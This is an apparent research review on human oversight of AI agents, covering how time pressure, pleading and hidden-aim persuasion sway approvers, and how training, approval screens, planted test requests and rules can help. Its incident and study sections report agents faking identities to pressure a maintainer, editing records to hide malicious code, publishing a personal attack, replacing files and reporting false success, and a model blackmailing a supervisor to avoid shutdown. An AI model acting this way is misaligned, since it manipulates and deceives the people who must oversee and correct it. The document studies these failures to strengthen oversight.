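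More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Those with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower on reliance than those with under five, three times the effect of the countdown. This suggests that better overseers could help, but only two participants had under five years' experience. Experts felt more confident in their estimates when they had the AI, and the more confident they felt while using it, the more they relied on it.

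### Whether hurry lets more errors through

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 members of the public on face matching, a routine task for passport officers. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and said whether the faces were of the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

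After seeing the AI's verdict, participants switched answers on 17.7% of trials when they had seen the faces for two seconds and on 14.8% when they had seen them for ten. Much of the extra switching was reasonable, because hurried first answers were less accurate and so disagreed more often with the answers of a system that was usually right. The system's help raised participants' accuracy from 65% to 79%, still well below the system's accuracy alone.

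When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict lowered people's accuracy by 44% of the starting value in the two-second trials and by 31% in the ten-second trials. The difference between the two speeds was not statistically significant, and each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed. The experiment doesn't show that time pressure makes people miss more of the system's errors, but it was too small to rule that out. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with easier faces, had the same pattern and no statistically significant effects.

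People's initial confidence made a clearer difference. Participants who had only guessed switched to a wrong verdict on 33% of trials, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain. An overseer who has not opened the log has no view of their own to defend, so they are in much the same position as the guessers.

Studies of luggage screening are less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Rieger and Manzey (2020), *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, as evidence that people can rely less on a machine when time is short. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports no sign that time pressure made people depend more on an automated aid, and offers a good explanation. The aid was right 85% of the time, and people were more accurate without it, so they had little reason to follow it. Earlier studies that found more dependence set much tighter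 time limits, which may have left participants no choice.

This fits the other results. People seem to rely on a machine when they can't do the task in the time they have and believe the machine can. If so, whether a deadline is dangerous depends on how long a check takes. Eleven minutes is long enough to find out when a program last connected to "orders_copy", but far too short to review a thousand lines of code.

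In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people searched an image less when they were in a hurry and also when they had an automated aid, which they followed without checking thoroughly themselves. An overseer who has a deadline and a confident recommendation from an AI has both reasons to check less.

### Advice that comes first

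In the 2020 luggage experiments, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. Time pressure harmed the performance of people who received the machine's advice before inspecting the image as much as it harmed that of people working alone. It did not harm the performance of people who received the advice after their own inspection. Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can protect people from the effects of time pressure only if it follows their own assessment.

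The pathologists and the face matchers also answered alone before they saw any advice. With an approval request, the overseer learns what the agent proposes before forming any view of whether it is a good idea. In the drift-diffusion model, the request may move the starting point towards "approve", and a biased starting point affects decisions most when people are hurried. So these experiments probably understate how far a hurried overseer would follow an agent. Rosbach and colleagues cite a supporting study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicting students' performance adjusted less from an AI's suggestion when time was short.

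Software could ask overseers for their judgment before showing them the agent's proposal, but it is unclear what it would ask. Overseers are unlikely to have an opinion on deleting a database called "orders_copy" until someone proposes it. The software could instead show the facts about the database before the agent's reasons for deleting it.

### Countdowns and money at stake

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared a time limit with a threat to people's pay. Its 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people alone get right only about 55% of the time. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and answered again. By design, the AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Each correct answer earned 50 cents. For participants whose pay was threatened, each wrong answer also cost 80 cents. Those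 with a time limit earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds, with a timer running on the screen.

One group saw only the AI's verdict, and a second also saw which words in the review had influenced the verdict. A third read a short justification of the verdict that the researchers had asked ChatGPT to write. ChatGPT could have justified the opposite verdict just as easily. The third group is the most like an overseer, because an agent asking for approval usually gives fluent reasons for its own proposal.

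Haduong and Smith measured how often people who started out wrong accepted correct advice, and how often people who started out right rejected wrong advice. Someone who always followed the AI's advice would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

In the group that read ChatGPT's explanations, the time limit significantly lowered both scores, for accepting correct advice and for rejecting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith attribute this to greater reliance on the AI, and one participant did report simply going along with it in the timed cases. But greater reliance alone would have raised the first score, so the fall in both suggests that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. A statistical model of all three groups clearly linked pressure only to a lower second score, so the better-supported finding is that people under pressure rejected less wrong advice.

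The countdown also made people hurry more than they needed to. Participants spent an average of 30 seconds on each review without a time limit, but only 20 seconds with a 30-second limit. This suggests that a false deadline in an approval request could do harm even when it gives the reviewer enough time.

The threat to pay, by contrast, made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the advice, with almost no change in accuracy. Losing 80 cents is a very mild version of the warning that management will ask whether the approver is right for the job, but it is the closest these experiments come to it. Extra care may also have made little difference because careful reading hardly helps anyone spot a fake review. It would help an overseer more if the log contained the answer. Even so, participants who read ChatGPT's explanations did slightly worse on both scores when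 their pay was at risk, so personal stakes do not reliably make people more discerning.

### A robot that asked to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested how people respond when a machine appears to want something from them, which none of the machines in the experiments above did. Each of the 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering its questions. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

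Of the 43 people who heard the robot plead to stay on, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Those who switched it off despite its plea also hesitated longer, for an average of 10.0 seconds compared with 4.7 when it didn't object. The effect is large, but the sample is small, so the true share of people who would leave a pleading robot on could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%.

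The robot's earlier manner had less effect than the researchers expected. It had joked and talked about itself with half of the participants and kept strictly to the task with the others, but this made no significant difference to whether they left it on. Participants hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had kept to the task suddenly pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. If so, a dry, technical agent that makes one emotional appeal might delay an overseer longer than an agent that is always chatty.

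Not all 13 people gave way to emotion. Some explained that they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about doing something wrong, or believed the experimenter when he said the choice was theirs. Leaving the robot on also had no bad consequences, whereas an overseer who fails to stop an agent may lose a database.

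People behave very differently when someone in charge gives them an instruction. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. Many felt uncomfortable and sorry for the robot, but all of them went to the maximum when the experimenter urged them on. In another experiment, every participant obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. These results suggest that emotional appeals are most effective when people are free to choose, which is a reason to give overseers a firm rule instead of leaving each refusal to their discretion. But people who obey an instruction to switch a machine off may be just as quick to obey one to approve its request.

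### Advisers with a hidden aim

An agent can influence a decision without pleading or threatening. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some dilemmas were about money, such as which product to buy, and others were about personal conflicts. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents and rated them again. The first agent was neutral and tried to help the participant. The second had a secret instruction to steer the participant towards a harmful option. The third had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics to use.

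| Type of dilemma | Agent | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Money | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Money | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Personal | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Personal | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Personal | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The figures in the table come from the paper's results section, but its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent on decisions about money. With either figure, a much larger share of people moved to a harmful option when the agent had a hidden aim.

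The list of tactics added almost nothing. The agent that had it mostly chose pleasant tactics, such as charm and making people feel good about an option. It used urgency in only 3.0% of its replies about money and 0.3% of its replies about personal dilemmas, and guilt in 2.4% and 5.1%, respectively. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about urgent messages. It does suggest that an overseer who has learned to distrust countdowns and threats could still be easily swayed by an agent that is friendly and reasonable.

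Most participants did not notice that anything was wrong. In the money dilemmas, 87% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden aim found it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral agent. In their comments on these dilemmas, 29% of participants who had faced manipulative tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who had faced the hidden aim alone. Heavy-handed manipulation therefore seems a poor strategy, since it raised suspicion more often and worked no better than the hidden aim alone.

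Nobody in this experiment stood to lose real money, and people may be more careful when they do. The agents also had a whole conversation to persuade people, while an approval request may be a few lines long. Neither this experiment nor the robot experiment separates the effect of urgency from that of everything else an agent might say. A closer test would be to send overseers the same request with and without a deadline, like the two versions of the "orders_copy" message.

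### Agents that pressed real people

In July 2026 an AI agent pressured a real person who had to approve its work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a way into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, left the exercise and submitted malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical report on one of these accounts, which posed as a separate person endorsing the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

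The pressure in this case came from apparent agreement, which may be harder to resist than a deadline because it looks like evidence. An endorsement from a second, independent programmer who has read the code is a good reason to trust it a little more. Here, one agent was behind both accounts, so the endorsement added no evidence.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of the 122 runs of the exercise. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible for the agent to succeed by permitted means. AISI knows of no real harm from these actions, but warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

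*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes another agent that put pressure on a person, after he had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions, and the person was a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The agent published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision. Like the threat to the approver's job in the "orders_copy" message, this made refusing worse for the person who refused, without improving the code. Even if such an attack fails, the next maintainer may remember it when deciding whether to refuse.

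Two incidents can't show how often people give way. They also come from a biased sample, because a maintainer who accepted a fake colleague's word might never find out. Both maintainers were judging code from strangers, which people in their position learn to distrust. An overseer whose company installed the agent, and who has approved its last two hundred requests, would probably be less suspicious.

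### What developers forbid and what models do

Developers can reply that their models should not behave like this. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should act, includes the rule "not attempting to deceive or manipulate your principal hierarchy", which Lynch and colleagues quote. The principal hierarchy is the people and companies whose instructions the model acts on, so the rule covers an overseer who answers approval requests. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published nothing comparable for its Gemini models.

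A rule against deception clearly forbids an invented deadline but is harder to apply to a true one. If the disk will fill up at 14:30, the overseer needs to know, and an agent that kept quiet to avoid causing alarm would be failing at its job. The warning about the overseer's career is more clearly manipulative, even if it is accurate, because it has no bearing on whether the deletion is safe. Many cases between these two are hard to judge, because the agent mentions only true and relevant facts but puts the frightening ones first.

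Models have had mixed results in tests of whether they keep to such rules. Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times each in a simulated AI laboratory where a project lead had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid something once. The other ten models never did, although all of them sometimes interfered openly without permission. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never hid anything could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. Lynch and colleagues had also searched for a scenario that would produce failures, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

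In one of these runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the files the experiment needed with blank ones and then reported a routine success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary left out any local changes. Specific questions can therefore reveal what a general report leaves out, although nobody should count on a dishonest agent to confess.

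In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes an earlier test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on this test. Thorstad argues that such results are too narrow to support broad conclusions, and notes that in a different test, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown once their instructions explained how or why to shut down. Because the supervisor in the blackmail test was fictional, the test did not show whether a person would give in to the threat.

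After the July incident, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely, in a statement quoted by Axios in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI reported that it could not tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional exercise, or how likely agents are to act this way outside tests. It was also rechecking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

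## Training and equipping the overseer

Apart from the pathologists, few of the people in these experiments had prepared for the task. Fire commanders and intensive care nurses prepare for years, and many of them make good decisions in seconds with lives at stake. An employer who wants people to stay in charge of AI agents can argue that overseers do badly because nobody has trained them or shown them the right information.

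### How fire commanders decide in seconds

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience about how they had commanded a difficult fire. Each told the whole story, and the interviewers then went back over it to find points where the commander could have acted differently. They found 156 points across all the interviews, and there was any sign that the commander had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of them. At over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually suits it.

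Klein and his co-workers called this a recognition-primed decision. Kahneman and Klein describe the steps in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The commander thinks of one plausible action and imagines carrying it out in this particular building. If it would work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if no adjustment helps. The method is fast because the commander doesn't compare options, but imagining the action still serves as a check. An overseer who approves a command because it looks familiar has skipped that check.

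In the drift-diffusion model, skill could make a hurried person more accurate because it raises the drift *v*, the rate at which evidence accumulates. With the same narrow boundaries that left a hurried person right 73% of the time, tripling the drift from 1 to 3 raises accuracy to 95%. An unhurried novice is equally accurate but takes nine times as long.

The interviews are better evidence of how commanders decide than of how often they are right. Klein and colleagues relied on people's memories of their own thinking, though they guarded against one bias by first pressing commanders to describe a deliberate comparison. Experts also fail under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the most advanced ships in the US Navy, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, and the Navy responded by funding research on decisions under stress.

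### Whether approving requests builds the same skill

Kahneman, known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein, known for showing how well it can work, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. For example, burning buildings usually show signs before they collapse, and a fire commander soon finds out whether a building has collapsed. By contrast, nobody can reliably learn to pick individual shares by instinct, because public information contains almost no usable cues to their future price. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

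Approving agent actions partly meets the first condition. The logs often contain good cues, such as the time of the last connection to "orders_copy". But the request itself may contain none, and anyone who has tampered with the agent may have chosen what the overseer sees. Cues can also go out of date when the developer replaces the underlying model with one that makes different mistakes.

The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. If the overseer approves the deletion and the accounts department needed the database for its year-end report, the overseer may hear about it weeks later, or never. An overseer who refuses will usually not learn whether the deletion would have been safe. Harmful requests are also rare. If they make up one in a thousand, a person who answers 200 requests a day will see one about every five working days, and may not recognise it even afterwards.

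Hundreds of uneventful approvals can make the overseer feel skilled. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments that teach people the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

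Skill in one part of a job may not extend to another. Auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, an engineer may see at once that a disk cannot be filling as fast as an agent reports, yet have no skill at noticing when an agent's explanation is misleading. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, so the engineer can't use it to tell which of their judgments are skilled.

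Employers can teach overseers some of what they don't learn on the job. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases, identified the cues they were using, including some that had not appeared in the medical literature, and used these cues to train new nurses. A company could interview its best engineers in the same way about requests from AI agents that turned out to be bad.

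Klein's "premortem" would also fit into eleven minutes. A team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. An overseer who imagines that deleting "orders_copy" was a disaster might write "it was the only good copy" or "the billing program was reading from it", and both are easy to check.

### Practice under pressure

Practising in calm conditions may not prepare people to perform under stress. In *Stress Exposure Training*, Driskell and Johnston ask readers to imagine adding numbers in their heads at a desk, then doing so with visitors in the room, a radio and television on, lights flickering, salespeople phoning and a $1 fine for each unit of error. Stress-exposure training, also called pressure training, has people practise a skill in conditions like these.

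In *Pressure training for performance domains*, Low, Sandercock and colleagues pooled experiments from sport and other fields such as law enforcement. With one outlier removed, the average benefit of pressure training was 0.67 standard deviations (interval 0.43 to 1.12), which means about 75% of trained people do better than the average untrained person. Both novices and experienced people benefited, and longer training did not clearly work better than shorter training.

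*Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, describes an experiment in which 17 police officers practised shooting in three one-hour sessions. Some faced an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges that hurt, while the rest shot at cardboard targets. Before training, both groups shot worse when an opponent was firing at them. Afterwards, the officers who had practised against an opponent no longer shot worse under fire, while the others shot as badly under fire as before.

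There are two reasons to expect less from such training for overseers. First, the evidence on preparing people mentally for performance is of mixed quality. *Effects of psychological skills training on self-control, perceived physical self-defense capacity* (2026), a trial with elite wrestlers, cites a meta-analysis in which the benefits of psychological training were less consistent in the better studies, and a review which found that nearly all earlier reviews of the subject were of critically low quality. Second, Low and colleagues studied physical and technical skills. A police officer already knows what a good shot is and has to keep shooting well while afraid, whereas an overseer first has to work out whether the request is harmful.

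Pressure training is therefore most likely to help with the parts of the job that resemble technical skills, such as finding the right log, reading the exact target and locating a second backup. An employer could stage a false outage with two managers on the line, then send the trainee the alarming version of the "orders_copy" request. The trainee would have to find the last connection time before answering. An instructor would then immediately reveal whether the deletion was safe, providing the quick feedback that real approvals lack.

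### What developers and employers owe the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the daily work of oversight undoes the overseer's training, or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, but the operator must still take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle, which are often the hardest. A programmer who lets an agent write all the code will gradually know less about the code they are supposed to review.

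Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make agents worse. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. Such summaries will make careful review less likely.

They divide the remedies between two groups. Developers should add deliberate friction at important moments and design displays that direct attention to what matters. For example, software could ask the overseer to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to say what evidence would change their mind. It could also group related actions so the overseer judges a complete piece of work instead of twenty fragments. For the database request, the approve button could stay inactive until the overseer enters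 the time of the last connection, which they would have to find in the log because the agent's message doesn't include it.

Employers should give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They should also make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving, and drop productivity targets that penalise careful reading. Scheduled breaks and rotations have an important advantage over friction, because they don't depend on a tired person realising that they are tired.

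The evidence that using agents wears down skill is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into older kinds of automation, programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether overseers get worse at catching bad requests after a year of supervising agents. Rosbach and colleagues found that experienced pathologists relied less on AI, which supports the advice to keep practising, but those pathologists may differ from their juniors in other ways.

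Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that people need attention and judgment to use an explanation. They also admit that their own remedies have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, and software that records how long each review takes is a form of workplace surveillance.

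### A screen that connects the evidence

The approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues (November 2026) shows how much a developer can gain without training anyone. It tested four screens, with 20 volunteers on each and 960 decisions in total. The first was the plain prompt, and the second added the exact details of the command. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in a sentence or two above the buttons.

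| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

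Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts, measured by comparing the new screen with the full log, is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the new screen lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points relative to the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The new screen saved about five seconds per decision. The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

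The new screen also made people refuse more harmless requests than the plain prompt did, so its value depends on how common and how serious harm is. If approving a harmful request is a hundred times as bad as refusing a harmless one, then at the rates in the table, replacing the plain prompt with the new screen reduces the total loss when more than about one request in 530 is harmful. That calculation leaves out reviewers' time, and at 200 requests a day, the extra 17 seconds per request would add almost an hour. An overseer who sees a few serious requests a week can easily spare the time, but one who handles a steady stream of trivial requests will be tempted to skim.

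The new screen did not help with the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several steps. In these cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the new screen. These numbers are small, but a short statement may not be enough to explain a long chain.

The software that writes the statement can also miss violations. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an action would break the user's instructions. When it misses one, the overseer might see a reassuring screen that omits the crucial link. The volunteers also faced no deadlines or threats, so it is not known whether people would still read the screen with a countdown running.

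### Agents that deceive their own users

A well-organised screen helps if the overseer is already deciding whether an action is safe. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied people trying to get work done with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. Their 303 participants, recruited online, were mostly well educated and used AI often. Each spent about 40 minutes in a simulated office and completed three of nine tasks. In one task, a hidden note in a job application made the agent favour that candidate. In another, the agent recommended a malicious software package.

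Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything when their only warning was a disclaimer at the start, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a small reminder beside every answer and 25.0% of those who got an alert that stopped their work when the agent produced something suspicious. The rate across all three groups was 14.1%. Only about a quarter of the disclaimer group remembered seeing it.

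How much the alert helped depended on how easily people could check the agent's work:

| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question with web sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Reviewing and answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

People can spot a poor cover letter at a glance, but comparing travel prices takes work. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should both interrupt people and make checking easy. An alert on the "orders_copy" request would therefore help more if it showed the last connection time instead of only "Are you sure?"

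People who saw the reminder or the alert but noticed no attack often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as evidence of a careful system. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

Technical expertise did not help participants notice attacks. With only the disclaimer, 6.8% of participants with advanced technical skills noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of the others. None of the technical experts noticed the malicious software package, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's output and trust the process behind it, which fits what Kahneman and Klein report about auditors and fraud. Only about five experts and eleven others noticed an attack in the first comparison, so it can't establish that experts are worse, but it does make it hard to argue that hiring experts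 is enough.

People who rated themselves confident in spotting AI problems did no better than the rest, while those who reported relying on their own judgment did somewhat better, at 19.6%. Stress made no visible difference, with participants who felt little stress during a task noticing 8.35% of attacks and those who felt more noticing 8.15%. However, nobody was under the kind of pressure an outage creates.

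The comparison between warnings is less certain than the low overall rate. Li and colleagues' methods section describes three groups of about 100 people each, but their results section lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. By the second set of numbers, only three more people noticed in the alert group than in the reminder group, which could easily be chance. Every task also contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would have suspected an honest agent.

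Li and colleagues propose using their simulated office as a "flight simulator" where people can safely experience being deceived. Over 90% of those who had noticed an attack after a reminder or alert said they would be more cautious in future. This is weak evidence that the training works, because these people had done best and nobody tested whether they later behaved differently.

### Stopping without spotting the trick

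People may not need to recognise deception to avoid its effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Participants could watch the agent's plan and actions side by side and take over at any time. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent.

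However, supervisors said they had not noticed the manipulative designs 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people using the websites alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Eight described switching between the agent's plan and its actions and often missing steps, and thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. The agent's choice of where to look narrowed the supervisors' attention, even though they faced no threat.

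Supervisors still did well because many ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without knowing what was wrong. Someone who ended every task would score even better, but the result suggests overseers can protect themselves with this simple habit even when their attention has narrowed.

### The phishing trials and what to train instead

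The best evidence against relying on training comes from research on phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent emails to get people to click on a link or give away a password. Spotting these emails resembles approving an AI's requests in that a few harmful messages arrive among many ordinary ones, and the harmful ones often claim to be urgent. In an eight-month randomised trial, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025).

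Employees who had recently completed their annual security training were no less likely to fall for simulated phishing emails. Ho and colleagues also tested training that appeared when someone fell for one, a good time to teach because the mistake is fresh, but the improvement was only 1.7%, according to heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*. This study is much stronger evidence than any study of overseers because it measured what thousands of people did at work.

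Part of the explanation is that employees hardly took the training. The trade publication HR Dive reports that about 75% of them spent a minute or less on it, and a third closed the page without engaging. The University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* reports that those who completed interactive sessions did better in later tests than those given static information. However, people who finish an interactive course may have been more careful to begin with, and even their improvement was small compared with the threat.

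Defenders of training can reply that these courses taught the wrong skill. The courses tried to make people better at spotting fakes, but a good fake has few visible signs. The police officers improved by rehearsing what to do, without having to detect anything subtle first. An overseer could likewise rehearse one response to every request for a permanent deletion: open the record, confirm what the target is, find a second copy, and refuse if any step fails. A convincing lie would then have less effect, because the overseer would run the same checks whether or not the message seemed suspicious.

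This reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from experiments on physical skills and from a habit that Tang and colleagues happened to observe. Accepting the reply also means accepting part of the case against human judgment, because a response that people carry out every time is close to a checklist. Overseers would still need judgment to decide what the records mean and to handle cases that nobody foresaw when designing the drill.

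### Testing reviewers with planted requests

An employer can test whether the training and equipment work by planting harmful requests among the real ones. The software creates requests that a careful overseer should refuse, and blocks the action if the overseer approves one. An overseer's catch rate is the share of planted requests they refuse.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest such tests for banks. Under their proposal, a bank could not describe an agent as subject to human approval just because its settings require a click. The records would have to show that reviewers take time and sometimes change or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues would use a missed test as a reason for a break, a change of task or more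 training.

Planted requests also help with the feedback problem. The software can show reviewers within seconds that they approved something harmful and which record would have revealed it. This gives them experience closer to a fire commander's, provided that the planted requests resemble real failures, because reviewers will learn to spot any quirk the planted requests all share.

*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes software for a more demanding test. Before approving an action, the reviewer types a prediction of what it will do, and the software compares this with what it actually does. A reviewer who approves by habit will struggle to predict accurately. Sabri also plans to record how often reviewers reject harmless requests. Like Hsu and colleagues, Sabri describes a design without reporting results.

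A meaningful score takes a fair number of tests. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted requests has an observed catch rate of 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If one request in a hundred is planted, a reviewer who handles 200 requests a day needs ten working days to see 20 tests. Overseers who see only the few requests that automated review escalates would need either years of testing or a queue made up mostly of fakes, which might lead them to assume that every alarming request is a test.

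A company could give its reviewers the same harmful request in neutral and urgent wording and pool the results, a comparison missing from the experiments on AI persuasion. About 100 tests of each version would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their accuracy from 90% to 75%. The simulated emails in the phishing trial were planted tests too, and they measured employees' weaknesses far better than the training corrected them.

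## Rules that settle the answer in advance

An engineer who runs the same checks before every permanent deletion is following a decision that somebody made earlier, when nobody was in a hurry. The case for deciding in advance is that the earlier decision is usually better. The people who write a rule can ask who uses a database, test the rule on last year's requests and correct it after a failure. An alarming message can't influence them, because they wrote the rule before the message was sent.

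A rule also makes refusal less risky for the overseer. The threat in the "orders_copy" message works by making refusal look like a personal failing, and an overseer who can point to company policy has less to fear from it. Calm people tend to underestimate how much strong emotion will affect their decisions (the hot-cold empathy gap), which is another reason to settle the matter beforehand instead of relying on good intentions.

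A rule is a procedural safeguard if it prevents the harm even when the overseer notices nothing odd and believes every word of the message. Otherwise, it depends on perceptual vigilance. "Take extra care with urgent requests" fails this test because the overseer is convinced that the request is fine. "Delete a database only after the software has found a second copy" passes if the software itself checks for the copy. A form on which the agent ticks "second copy exists" would fail because the agent could tick the box when no copy exists.

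The share of harmful requests that a rule stops is *c* × *f*, where *c* is the share of harmful requests the rule covers and *f* is how often people or software carry it out when it applies. The formula doesn't include the overseer's ability to spot deception, which is a large advantage because only a quarter of the people in Li and colleagues' simulated office noticed an attack even with an alert. But a rule's writers may not foresee a case, and people may not follow the rule.

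### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. Both carried TCAS, an automatic collision warning system that first alerts the crew to nearby aircraft. If the danger grows, it plays a spoken order such as "climb" or "descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, according to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

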